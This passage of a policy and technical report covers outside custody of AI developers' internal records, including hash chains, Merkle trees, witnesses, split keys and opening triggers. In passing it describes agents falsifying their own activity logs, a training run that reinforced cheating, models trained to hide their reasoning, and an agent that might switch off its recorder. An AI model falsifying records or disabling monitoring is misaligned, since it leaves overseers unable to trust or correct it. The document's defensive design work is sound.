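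The auditor has a right to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. But the developer may impose security rules, including limits on "note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials", and may require the auditor to read everything on its premises. An auditor could therefore read Lind's warning in March, leave without a copy, and be unable to prove a year later that it existed. The developer keeps the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is in use plus five years, and the state receives a redacted version.

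The penalties are also weak. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company that the audit rule covers, $1 million is less than a day's revenue. The law lists the violations that carry these fines, including failing to have an audit and failing to report an incident, but it does not list failing to keep records.

The FRONTIER Act, a proposal in Congress, would create licensed organisations to judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*, support it, arguing that the public learned of this summer's AI break-ins only because the companies chose to disclose them. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the MONITOR Act, which would require approval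 before an advanced model's release, and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, which would put government evaluators inside the companies. All three seem to rely on inspection, though a regulator with inspectors on site could later demand copies of records.

Under the White House accord of September 2026, developers choose their own auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that kept poor records would face criticism but no legal penalty.

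| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What outsiders can do | What outsiders hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with some parts still to apply | Regulators can request documents and evaluate general-purpose models | Only documents they have requested |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Independent evaluators test models | No standing copy of internal records |
| California SB 53 | In force | The state receives incident reports and risk summaries | Those reports and summaries |
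| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | The state receives incident reports and risk summaries | Those reports and summaries |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | Auditors inspect internal materials | The state gets a redacted report; the developer may stop auditors from keeping copies |
| Federal bills | Pending | Licensed or government evaluators would inspect | Apparently no standing copy |
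| White House accord | Voluntary | Auditors inspect what the company shows them | No standing copy |

Mackenzie Arnold (2026) of the legal research institute LawAI argued in August that voluntary reports from AI companies had "proven insufficient". Arnold called for more visibility into internal use and for mandatory incident reports backed by the ability to investigate serious incidents. Such powers would be weaker without an archive, because a company could delete its records before investigators demanded them.

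### What a private contract should contain

Until a law requires custody, a contract has to supply all four elements. Like an escrow agreement, it needs a third signatory with the power to refuse changes. Some of its clauses would apply from the first day:

- **Scope.** The contract lists the systems, message channels and kinds of decision it covers, and says how soon each copy must arrive. The developer can't shorten the list without the third signatory's consent.
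- **Ownership.** The holder owns its copies. The developer keeps its intellectual property but grants a permanent right to store the records and produce them under the agreed rules.
- **Production.** The developer consents in advance to the opening of records after a trigger. If it objects to a particular request, a named arbitrator decides within ten days, and the holder preserves everything in the meantime.
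- **Other people's information.** The developer makes sure that its agreements with staff, customers and suppliers allow the copying. Otherwise it may have no right to hand over what they wrote.
- **Gaps.** The developer explains any missing records within two days and pays for an independent investigation if the explanation is inadequate. A named executive certifies every three months that the feed is complete.

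US courts generally refuse to enforce a sum that punishes a breach instead of compensating for it, so a huge fine for each gap would probably be unenforceable, even if it might seem a stronger deterrent. A court is more likely to uphold a requirement to pay for an investigation, because the cost is a real loss. An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate could also face a fraud claim.

Other clauses matter only when the relationship breaks down, and the simplest case is withdrawal. If either side could leave on 30 days' notice, a developer planning a risky internal launch in May could give notice in March and avoid sending the holder any records of the launch. A one-year notice period would require the developer to keep sending records until the following March. The holder should publicly announce any notice of withdrawal on the day it arrives.

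A developer could also move its research into a sister company that never signed the contract. The contract should therefore bind every company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. It should also require anyone receiving the model weights or the training code to accept the same duties first. A buyer who wanted the models but not the archive would then have to negotiate with the third signatory.

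Insolvency is harder, because a bankrupt US company can usually reject a contract that both sides are still performing. The holder would then have only a claim for damages, alongside the other creditors. But the US Supreme Court held in 2019 that rejecting a contract doesn't take back rights the company has already granted. Owning each copy on arrival is therefore much safer for the holder than relying on a promise of future access. The developer should pay for storage several years ahead. Whoever winds up the company should be able to consult the copies, as a trustee can under the brokers' rule, but not recall or sell them.

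A developer could escape a contract that covered only named offices or data centres by moving work abroad. The duty to keep and produce records should therefore apply to all work on the developer's models, including work by contractors, wherever the staff and computers are. Foreign privacy or security laws may forbid sending some records out of the country. In that case, a second holder could keep them there and send their fingerprints to the main archive. An arbitration clause would help with enforcement, since about 170 countries have agreed to recognise one another's arbitration awards.

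### Whether a contract would hold under pressure

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a contract under which an outside supervisor could halt a developer. They concede that a contract "binds least when it matters most". A developer ordered to stop work worth years of effort could withdraw, restructure, or move to a country where the contract has no force.

This objection is less damaging to an archive than to a supervisor. A developer can escape a supervisor's order to stop by quitting, but if it quits an archive, the holder keeps everything already sent, perhaps including the first discussions of whatever the developer now wants to hide. The holder could still lose future records, because the developer could ignore the notice period, stop sending them and let the holder sue. The holder would have lost very little money, so damages would be small, and a court order to resume might take months.

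Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers make supervision a condition of doing business. These parties could require outside custody of logs in the same way, but they differ in how much pressure they could apply and how quickly.

Insurers have good reason to want an archive because they need reliable evidence to assess claims. They could refuse to cover a loss if the relevant records were missing. But Freedman and Hadfield point out that insurers still have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks, so the market for insuring them barely exists. A rich developer could also go without insurance. And insurers worry about losses they might have to pay for, which may not include harm from a chief executive quietly gaining political power.

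Customers could require in their purchasing terms that an outside party hold the developer's logs. Hospitals and banks have to defend decisions they make with AI, so they might prefer a developer whose records somebody else can check. But they are mostly interested in the product they buy, and may not know or care about a more capable model that the developer uses only internally. Switching suppliers also takes time, so the threat to leave would work better against a gradual decline in record-keeping than against a decision an executive makes in one evening.

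Cloud providers have the most power because they could cut off a developer's computing within hours, but they also have a lot to lose by doing so. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic's computing deals in the 11 months to August 2026 were worth up to $517 billion. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and sell it computing power, and Google also trains its own models in its own data centres. A provider with these interests is unlikely to cut off a huge customer over missing logs. A threat to withhold additional capacity until the feed resumed might be more credible.

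Private pressure of this kind has some precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house examined member banks when rumours spread about them. It published what it found and suspended or expelled banks that failed the examination. Rosenbacke and colleagues use this history to argue that oversight can start by agreement and become law later. But expulsion hurt a bank because it needed the other members to settle payments. AI developers don't depend on one another in that way, and the first to accept an archive might take on burdens that its rivals avoid. To address this, the contract could take effect only after an agreed number of developers had signed.

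Private conditions would probably be enough to make a developer comply if it wants to keep its reputation and suppliers. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that these conditions won't hold back an unwilling developer, and think lasting oversight needs a statute with compulsory reporting and sanctions. A statute would remove the option of withdrawing, but its penalties would need to be much larger than those in Illinois to matter to a company that spends hundreds of billions of dollars on computing.

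Before such a statute exists, a developer with a custody contract could give states some power to enforce the arrangement by writing the archive into its published safety framework. California already allows fines for developers that fail to follow their own frameworks. Illinois will require large developers to follow theirs from 2028, and the annual auditor would have to check that they do. A developer could still amend its framework to remove the archive, but in Illinois it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

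## Showing that records have not been changed or left out

A contract or statute can penalise a developer for altering or withholding records only if somebody can find out. Outsiders can detect alterations easily and with near certainty, using methods that have protected websites for more than a decade. Omissions are much harder to detect, and cryptography gives only limited help.

### Hashes and chains

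Cryptographers call a file's fingerprint a hash. The common method SHA-256 produces a hash of 32 bytes whether the file is a one-word reply or a year of transcripts, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A hash can therefore serve as a commitment, as Cox (2019) explains in *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients*. Somebody who has handed over a file's hash can't later pass off a different file as the original.

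A hash doesn't normally reveal the text behind it, but a very short message can be guessed from its hash. Someone who suspected an executive had sent a one-word reply could hash "noted", "no" and "approved" and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this.

Separate hashes don't show whether a whole record has been removed. A hash chain helps reveal this by including in each entry the hash of the entry before it. If Lind's warning is entry 40, its hash is included in entry 41, whose hash is included in entry 42, and so on. Anyone who wanted to remove the warning unnoticed would have to recompute every later entry.

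Each entry in a hash-chained log contains the hash of the entry before it, so a change to one entry shows up unless every later hash is recomputed. A person who controls the whole log can recompute them, and it takes a computer very little time. The chain also can't reveal a change to the last entry, because no later entry contains its hash. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain revealed the changes at nine positions but not at the final entry. An outsider who holds the latest hash and knows how many entries it covers can detect both a recomputed chain and a change to the last entry.

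### Proving that one record is among a billion

Checking a long chain is slow, since the outsider has to work through all the entries that follow the one in question. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes the check much shorter by combining hashes in pairs. With eight messages, it works like this:

1. Hash each message, which gives eight hashes.
2. Join neighbouring hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which gives four.
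3. Do the same again to get two hashes, and once more to get a single top hash.

A change to any message changes the top hash. Suppose Lind's warning is message 4. To prove that it is in the log, the developer supplies the hash of message 3, the combined hash of messages 1 and 2, and the combined hash of messages 5 to 8. The outsider hashes the warning, combines the result with the hash of message 3, and hashes the pair. The outsider then does the same with the other two hashes in turn, using the latest result each time. If the last result equals the top hash, the warning is in the log.

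Doubling the number of entries in a log adds only one hash to the proof that a given entry is included. After thirty doublings, the log has about 1.07 billion entries and the proof takes 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. For a year of sessions on Anthropic's main platform, at the upper estimate of 5.2 billion, a proof would take 33 hashes. Real systems may send more than this minimum. Cox describes a design that sends hashes in fixed blocks, which are easier to store and reuse, and a proof for a log of 100 million records then takes about 24 kilobytes.

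The outsider needs only the hash of the warning for this check, not its text. A record holder could therefore keep a proof of under one kilobyte for each decision record without reading the records.

A Merkle tree can also show that a log has only grown. Suppose the log contained messages 1 to 4 on Monday and messages 1 to 8 on Tuesday. Tuesday's top hash comes from joining Monday's top hash to the combined hash of messages 5 to 8. If the developer supplies that combined hash, anyone who kept Monday's top hash can confirm that the first four messages are still there and unchanged. By the formula in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), this proof takes at most 31 hashes for a log of a billion entries.

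### Signed summaries and witnesses

At regular intervals, the developer should send out a summary of the log with the number of entries, the top hash and the time. The developer signs the summary digitally with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Including the number of entries helps reveal deletions. In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) tested a log that did not record how long it should be, and they could delete entries from the end without detection.

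A dishonest developer could still keep two logs, showing the board one that includes Lind's warning and a regulator one that doesn't. Each log would pass every check on its own. Cox points out that the developer would have to keep up the deception forever, because each audience would expect later summaries to extend the one it had already seen. If the board and the regulator ever compared summaries, they would discover the deception.

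Witnesses make that comparison routine. A witness is an independent organisation that keeps the last summary it signed. When a new summary arrives, the witness checks the proof that entries have only been added to the log since then, and signs only if the proof is valid. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, the witness doesn't judge the log's contents. It also doesn't need to see them.

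Suppose an archive has five witnesses and accepts a summary only if at least three have signed it. Two conflicting summaries would need six signatures between them, so at least one witness would have to sign both. If the archive required four signatures, at least three witnesses would have to sign both, but the archive would stop accepting summaries whenever two witnesses were out of service.

Witness networks are new. transparency.dev describes 15 dedicated devices installed with trusted custodians. One team is responsible for all of them, and the project wants more independent operators. The network company IPng has tested one of its witnesses at 600 requests a second and with 50,000 logs, but its production witness is still under construction, according to IPng's *Certificate Transparency* page. An AI archive would send far fewer summaries than the test involved. Universities, foreign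 regulators and rival developers could act as witnesses without learning any of the AI company's secrets.

### The precedent of website certificates

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser receives a certificate in which a company called a certification authority vouches that the site belongs to the bank. If the authority makes a mistake or criminals break into it, an impostor may get a certificate for the bank's site. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and obtained a false certificate for Google, which somebody used against people in Iran.

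Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs, built with Merkle trees, that makes false certificates easier to discover. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to a log, whose operator returns a signed receipt. Browsers such as Chrome reject certificates that lack receipts, and website owners can search the logs for certificates they never ordered. Laurie and colleagues stress that the logs don't prevent anyone from issuing a false certificate.

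The receipts also help expose omissions. Anyone with a receipt can demand proof that the certificate is in the log, and if the operator can't provide it, the receipt is evidence against the operator. An AI archive could give receipts to employees. Lind could keep one at home, since it would be tiny and reveal nothing about the warning. If the warning later disappeared, Lind would have signed evidence that it had entered the log.

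Logging works better for certificates than for transcripts, for two reasons. A bank can recognise a false certificate because it knows which ones it ordered, whereas outsiders don't know what a developer's log should contain. Browsers also reject unlogged certificates, but a model works just as well when nobody logs its sessions.

A developer could give itself a similar reason to log everything by extending the rule that a model gets new access only after someone files an entry. It could also configure its computing cluster not to start a job or load new model weights without a receipt. Kainan and Hershman propose a similar gate for software that blocks a change if the record of the AI sessions behind it is missing or fails verification.

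Website security is moving further towards public logging. *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS*, published by Google in February 2026, announced a programme to protect certificates against quantum computers. The programme uses a new design from *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Westerbaan, Valenta and Valsorda, 2026) that makes public logging part of the certificate itself, so an authority has to log a certificate in order to issue it.

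However, accidental damage to these logs can be impossible to repair. In June 2021, monitors found that a single bit had flipped in one of the more than 65 million hashes in a log called Yeti2022. *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (O'Brien, 2021) reports that Chrome retired the log because repairing it would have required finding a record that matched the damaged hash, which nobody can do in practice. An archive should keep spare copies of its hashes and have a procedure for closing a damaged log and opening a new one. It should also look for the cause of any mismatch, but since accidents can cause one, a mismatch doesn't prove misconduct.

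### Unchanged, complete and true

Hashing can show that a record's text has not changed since the developer committed to it. It cannot show that the set includes every record that belongs in it, or that events happened as the records describe.

Carol Webb wrote in the decision log that both hidden failures were in low-priority jobs. A hash can prove that she wrote this on 12 March, but not that it is true. Every hash would also still match if somebody had removed a third failure from the monitoring team's report before the report reached the log.

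Protection depends on how quickly the developer commits to each record. In the slides for *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach note that their method covers only events from before the log's operator turned dishonest, and that outsiders don't know when that happened. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate that if a system records one event a second and commits after every 1,000 events, an attacker has up to about 17 minutes to change a record unnoticed. Committing after every ten events cuts this to ten seconds.

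Designers of recent systems acknowledge that their records may be incomplete. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their recorder doesn't try to guarantee completeness. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) reports measurements of completeness in ten test scenarios. The system recorded every expected model call and every expected tool call made through the standard connection it monitored. However, it captured only about 65% of all the evidence the scenarios should have produced, because it doesn't yet record some kinds of event. An outsider who checked only the signatures on these records would not have detected the missing evidence.

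### Finding what is missing

To find a missing record, an outsider needs a list of events from a source other than the log. The cloud provider's bill shows how much computing power the developer used, and the provider may also know which machines ran and when. Access logs show who signed in to the training systems or entered a secure building. The outsider can then compare these records with the log.

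One way to find missing records is to compare the chip-hours in a developer's log with the chip-hours its cloud provider billed. If the provider bills for a million chip-hours in a week and the log accounts for 991,000, the missing 9,000 might be an undisclosed training run or just crashed jobs and rounding errors. This method works better for large training runs than for small ones, because a missing job of only 50 chip-hours would be indistinguishable from ordinary errors.

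The other comparison matches individual events. The outsider picks a job from the provider's list, such as one that ran on 64 chips from 02:00 to 05:00 on Tuesday, and asks for the corresponding log entry with proof that it is in the tree. This can reveal small omissions if the list includes the job.

Both comparisons rely on the list being independent of the developer. A developer that rents its chips has a bill from another company to compare against, but one that owns its data centres, as Google does, produces its own figures. The electricity supplier's meter is a much cruder check. Access logs on the developer's servers have the same weakness unless copies go to the record holder immediately.

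Nobody can match billions of events individually, so the outsider would check a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the events on the independent list have no log entry, each check has a 1 − *p* chance of finding no gap. The chance that *n* checks find at least one gap is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Share of events missing | Chance that 300 random checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
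| 1 in 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 5 in 100,000 | 1.5% | About 60,000 |
| 1 in 100 million (a single event in a list of that length) | 0.0003% | 95 million |

Sampling is very good at detecting large omissions, however long the log is. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, uses the same arithmetic to check whether a storage company still has a customer's files. If the company has damaged 1% of the blocks in a file, checking 460 random blocks will detect the damage with a probability above 99%.

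But somebody could hide an abuse by deleting far less than 1% of the log. Webb would need to remove only one message. Random checks can discourage a developer from leaving out a whole platform, but they are nearly useless against the deletion of one embarrassing record.

The record holder should therefore check every event in the small categories where a single omission matters most. If a developer loads new model weights, changes training data or exempts someone from monitoring 2,000 times a year, a few reviewers could check all 2,000 events against independent lists. They would find even one missing entry, if the event appeared on a list. Receipts also help detect targeted deletion, because Lind would know which record to ask for.

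Ateniese and colleagues offer another defence for files that the record holder has already received. The depositor adds redundant data to each file so it can survive losing a few blocks. A dishonest holder would then have to destroy many blocks to make the file unreadable, and random checks would probably catch that. With reasonable settings, this improved the guarantee from about a one in 100 chance of an undetected loss to about one in ten billion. The developer could use this method to check that the holder is keeping the files intact, but it can't recover an event that nobody logged.

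### Who should write the log

Agents involved in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI falsified some records of their own activity, and hashing such records only preserves the false version. A separate program should therefore write the log, on a machine the agent has no password for, because an agent that could reach the program might switch it off for a few minutes. The signing key should be kept on a different machine, so that someone who broke into the logging machine couldn't also steal the key.

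Webb should not be able to change the recorder's settings, pause it or choose which jobs bypass it. Staff who maintain it should report to someone outside the research department, and any change to its settings should send an automatic notice to the record holder.

Full separation is difficult to achieve. Nguyen and Husain's system checks whether an agent is running the approved model using a report from the machine that hosts the agent, and anyone who controls that machine can falsify the report. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder on special hardware that signs a statement of exactly which software is running. An outsider could then confirm that the developer had not modified the recorder. They haven't built this yet, and an attacker might still bypass the recorder or steal the hardware's key.

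Their recorder also leaves out the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that reasoning varies between models, that it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. These objections are sensible for a business that rents a model, but much weaker for a developer that logs its own. If the developer adopted the same rule, investigators would lose useful leads.

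### What recent designs cost

Several research groups have built tamper-evident logs for AI agents this year and measured their performance. The methods were already well established, so the measurements are the most useful part of this work for anyone planning an archive.

| Design | Measured performance | A gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | Typically 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event | Misses events that never reach the recorder |
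| Agent Trust Infrastructure (Nguyen and Husain) | About 24 microseconds per log entry; 174 for all its security checks on a request | Misses deletions from the end of the log |
| RuntimeGuard-AI V2 (Beshane) | 27,193 requests a second, or about 242 if each record must be safely on disk first | Can't detect a second version of the log without an outside witness |
| NovaFabric (Seyedkazemi Ardebili) | At most 61.6 uploads a second | Doesn't capture some kinds of event |

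These figures come from prototypes, mostly running artificial workloads, but we can use them to estimate roughly how much computing a leading developer would need. If it ran 100 million sessions a week with 50 steps each, it would have to log about 8,300 steps a second. Most entries in the Agent Flight Recorder take 48 microseconds, but about one in a hundred takes around 30 milliseconds because the recorder then closes a batch and signs a summary. The average is about 350 microseconds per entry, so logging every step would keep about three processor cores busy, which is a trivial amount of computing for such a company.

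Waiting for records to be saved to disk is more of a constraint. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, points out that if a system lets an action proceed before saving its record, a crash can erase the evidence. The prototype's receipts therefore show whether the record had been saved to disk. One log can save about 242 records a second, so the developer would need around 35 logs to save every step before continuing. A single log could handle one record per session saved this way, or about 165 a second. A reasonable compromise is to save records of decisions and model changes before anyone acts on them, and to save routine steps in batches.

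NovaFabric would be too slow in its current form. At one session per upload, it could handle at most about 37 million sessions a week. In the test, which used 314 machines, it lost no data, but the slowest 1% of uploads took at least about 27 seconds. Seyedkazemi Ardebili traces the limit to software that handles requests one at a time, so better engineering could probably raise it.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also publish each summary on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company controls. In their tests, only this layer revealed a second version of the log. They estimate that it costs $2.30 per 100,000 events to publish a summary after every 100 events. For the developer above, that would be about $6 million a year. Publishing one summary a minute at the same price per summary would cost about $1,200 a year.

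They think a public blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral organisation to trust. In an archive with a record holder and several witnesses, the parties have already agreed on whom to trust, so the archive could probably manage without a blockchain, although publishing one summary there every minute would be a cheap backup.

### When somebody steals the signing key

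A thief who stole a developer's signing key could sign false entries or, as Nguyen and Husain warn, construct an entire alternative history that looks valid. But the thief couldn't change summaries that outside witnesses already hold. Someone who stole the key in June couldn't rewrite Lind's warning from March without contradicting those summaries.

In May 2020, attackers exploited a software flaw to break into a Certificate Transparency log run by the certification authority DigiCert, and gained access to the log's signing key. DigiCert discovered this the next day and stopped accepting new entries. Rowley (2020) wrote in *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* that the attackers didn't seem to realise they had the key, but that any receipt from after the break-in was suspect.

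Böck explains in *Private key of DigiCert Certificate Transparency log compromised* that the damage was limited because Chrome requires receipts from two different logs for every certificate. A thief with one key could forge only one of them. An AI archive could copy this rule by requiring one receipt signed by the developer and another by the record holder.

After a theft, the holder should freeze the log and find the last summary that the witnesses signed before the break-in. Entries after that point are suspect until somebody matches them with another copy. The developer can then open a new log with a new key, using the old log's last trusted summary as its first entry.

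The rules should also account for false claims of theft. A developer that wanted to disown an embarrassing entry could claim that a hacker had forged it. Entries that the witnesses covered before the alleged theft should remain valid evidence, and any claim of theft should lead to an outside investigation.

The rules should also set a deadline for replacing a stolen key, because owners often fail to act. *Private key leaks* (Ferry and Valadon, 2026) found 2,622 website certificates that were still valid although their secret keys had leaked online. It counted only 80 revocations by an authority, three of which gave a compromised key as the reason.

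Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that the person the company entrusts with the signing key could sign a false record, and that no later check on the record would detect it. Requiring two people to approve each use of the key would be impractical for thousands of entries a second, but it could work for changing the recorder or replacing the key. Routine signing could take place inside a device that never releases the key.

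Hash methods also become obsolete. Cox notes that SHA-1 was a reasonable choice in 1995, but that by 2017 researchers had found a practical way to produce two files with the same hash. If an archive is meant to last for decades, SHA-256 will probably become insecure while the archive is still needed. Before that happens, the holder should hash the old records again with a newer method and have the witnesses sign the result.

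## Deciding who may open the records, and when

Someone has to be able to open the archive for it to expose abuse, but letting outsiders read it at will puts the developer's secrets at risk. The designers therefore have to decide how much outsiders normally see, who can open the rest, and what has to happen before they can.

### Four levels of opening

Keeping every record sealed until a trigger occurs is the most cautious option, but sealed records don't help anyone notice an abuse in progress. If nobody outside the developer suspects that a model has a secret loyalty, no trigger occurs, and the model may train its successor while the evidence goes unread.

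In a slightly more open arrangement, the archive's holder answers approved questions without releasing the text. A panel might approve the question "How many people had unmonitored access to unreleased models in March, and who authorised it?" The answers can reveal abuses that somebody thought to ask about.

Answers can reveal more than the panel intended. Suppose it lets someone ask how many employees objected to the March launch, and then how many employees other than Jonas Lind objected. If the answers are one and zero, the questioner knows that Lind objected. The panel could refuse to give any count below five, but that would also hide a single overridden warning, which may be what an investigator needs. It is probably better to allow small counts and check each new question against the earlier ones.

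A third option is to let readers open random samples. This works badly for ordinary transcripts. If an attacker used 1,000 sessions out of 100 million in a week, a reader who opened 200 at random would have about a 0.2% chance of seeing any of the attacker's sessions. Sampling works better for small categories of records. If executives received 40 exemptions from monitoring in a month and the reader opened ten at random, each exemption would have a 25% chance of being read.

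An outside party that reads the records continuously catches the most, including abuses that are visible only over a long series of decisions. Apollo Research gives an example in its proposal for outside assessments of training runs, which MINT Lab summarises. A developer sees a model reasoning about something alarming and trains it on nicer-looking reasoning. Each correction may be sensible on its own, but after enough of them the developer has more or less trained the model to hide its reasoning.

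| Level | What it catches | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed until a trigger | Abuses that somebody already suspects | Almost nothing until an opening |
| Approved questions | Known patterns, such as unmonitored access | Facts that a questioner can infer from the answers |
| Random samples | Frequent abuses, or rare ones in small categories | The full text of the sampled records |
| Continuous reading | Most recorded abuses, if the readers are good enough | Everything, to every reader and to anyone who breaks in |

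An archive can set different levels of access for different records. It could keep ordinary transcripts sealed but answer approved questions about them, allow inspection of a sample of the exemptions from monitoring, and let a few readers see every decision record about a model's release. The most sensitive technical details in those decision records could stay sealed.

### Splitting the key

If one person holds the key to the sealed records, an attacker has to bribe, threaten or deceive only that person. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a key among several people. An archive that uses this method chooses how many of them must cooperate to recover the key.

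In a toy example, the secret is 7, and any three of five keyholders can recover it. All arithmetic is modulo 13, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 13.

1. The person setting up the system picks two random numbers, here 3 and 2, and writes the polynomial f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x². Its value at x = 0 is the secret.
2. Keyholder 1 receives f(1), keyholder 2 receives f(2), and so on. For example, f(2) is 7 + 6 + 8 = 21, which leaves 8. The five shares are 12, 8, 8, 12 and 7.
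3. Three points determine a quadratic curve, so any three keyholders can work out its value at zero. For the first three, the formula is f(0) = 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3).
4. They calculate 3 × 12 − 3 × 8 + 8 = 20, which leaves 7.

Two keyholders learn nothing about the secret. If only the first two cooperate, they know that the secret is 12 plus the third share, modulo 13. But the third share could be any number from 0 to 12, and each gives a different secret. A real key is a far larger number, so nobody can guess it.

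Requiring more of the keyholders to cooperate makes it harder to open the archive wrongly, but easier for keyholders to block a proper request. If any three of five keyholders can open the archive, and each independently has a 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.9%. The table also assumes that each keyholder independently has a 10% chance of refusing a proper request.

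| Rule | Chance that corrupt keyholders can open the archive | Chance that refusals block a proper request |
|---|---|---|
| One keyholder | 10% | 10% |
| Two of five | 8% | 0.05% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 8% |
| Five of five | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three of five looks like a reasonable compromise. Requiring four of five protects much better against wrongful opening, but roughly one proper request in 12 would fail.

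These figures depend heavily on the keyholders being independent. Suppose one foundation pays all five, and there is a 5% chance that somebody uses its money to make them all cooperate. The chance of a wrongful opening under the three-of-five rule then rises from 0.9% to about 5.8%. Requiring four of five only lowers it to about 5%.

If three keyholders are in one country, its security service could secretly make the same demand of all three on the same day. Forethought counts heads of state among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, so the archive's rules have to allow for this risk. Under a three-of-five rule, no country, funder or employer should have influence over more than two keyholders, because three could open the archive or block an opening. Under a four-of-five rule, the limit would be one, because two keyholders could block an opening.

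A split key also needs maintenance. Each batch of records should have its own key, so that opening one week's messages doesn't open ten years of them. Keyholders should practise opening a dummy record twice a year, because a lost or false share may otherwise go unnoticed until an emergency. If keyholder 3 in the example handed in 9 instead of 8, the calculation would give 8 instead of 7. When a keyholder leaves, the others can issue a completely new set of shares for the same secret. Old shares don't work with new ones, so a thief who stole two old shares would have to start again.

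### Triggers

A trigger for opening the records should be specific enough that people can't argue for months about whether it has occurred. "Serious damage" is too vague, and a developer's lawyers would dispute it. The contract could instead refer to any incident the developer must report under state law. But a developer could then keep the records closed by not reporting the incident, so a regulator's finding or the victim's own evidence should count too.

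The people who declare a trigger should not be the people who hold the key. A panel that could do both would only have to persuade itself. The rules might look like this:

| Trigger | Who can declare it | What the keyholders open |
|---|---|---|
| Records stop arriving for 48 hours without a good explanation | The record holder | Changes to logging and access in the previous week |
| A model causes a reportable incident | The developer's board, a regulator, or an independent panel | Decision records and transcripts about that model |
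| An employee shows evidence that an executive hid or overrode a warning | The independent panel | The warning, the reply and the related decision record |
| A court orders disclosure | The court | The records named in the order |

In the invented case, Lind could have gone to the panel in March with a receipt for the warning. The panel could have asked the keyholders to open only the warning and Carol Webb's reply. The board could have used the incident trigger a year later.

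Whoever asks to open the records should propose the scope, and the panel should approve it. The developer can comment but shouldn't decide. According to MINT Lab, METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in followed a scope agreed with OpenAI that excluded how the agents' behaviour arose during training. OpenAI's own report, published the same day, disclosed that a training run had reinforced complex cheating. The narrow scope was understandable because the investigators had only six days, but it left OpenAI as the only source on an important question.

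If a dangerous model may be about to act, nobody should have to wait for a hearing before opening the records. Even in an emergency, keeping the three-of-five rule, with keyholders on call and a deadline of perhaps four hours, is safer than letting two keyholders open the archive. Requiring only two would raise the chance of a wrongful opening to 8% and give anyone who wanted the records improperly a reason to declare an emergency. An emergency opening should cover only recent records about the danger. The panel should review it within a week and tell the developer, unless telling the developer would help the suspect.

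**Appeals.** In ordinary cases, the developer should be able to appeal before the keyholders open the records, on the grounds that the request is too broad, the records contain legal advice, or no trigger has occurred. Whoever asked to open the records should be able to appeal a refusal. The arbitrator named in the custody contract could hear both kinds of appeal.

**Time limits.** Permission to read should expire after, say, 60 days, so that one incident doesn't lead to permanent access. Sealing should also have a limit, because an executive might reasonably expect that nobody would ever read a record that could stay sealed forever. The archive could open every decision record to a small review panel after ten years, even without a trigger. The panel would publish only evidence of serious misconduct.

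### Getting answers without releasing the text

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted while it works, so even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read its contents. The hardware also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which program is running. An archive could load sealed records into an enclave, run an approved query on them, and release only the answer.

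The closest test so far involved a model instead of an archive. In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. AVERI didn't want Google to see its test questions, and Google didn't want AVERI to see its model. According to MINT Lab, both sides first approved the code that the enclave would run and agreed on who would receive the results. Google could keep some of its code secret, but the hidden parts could use only approved functions, none of which could reach the network. The encrypted questions and model then went into the enclave, and only AVERI could decrypt the model's answers.

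The encryption added less than 5% to the computing cost, according to measurements by the chipmaker NVIDIA. Most of the expense came from legal agreements and code review, so an archive should agree on its standard questions well before it needs them.

The test also had weaknesses that would be more serious in an archive:

- AVERI couldn't inspect all of the code, because rebuilding the model entirely from public components was too much work.
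- Outsiders couldn't independently reproduce the enclave's operating system from its source code.
- Google's own services signed and checked the attestation. If a developer did this for an archive of its own misconduct, the suspect would be vouching for the evidence.
- The whole model fitted on one chip. Searching a year of transcripts would take many more, and the project's next milestone is to make the method work across several machines.

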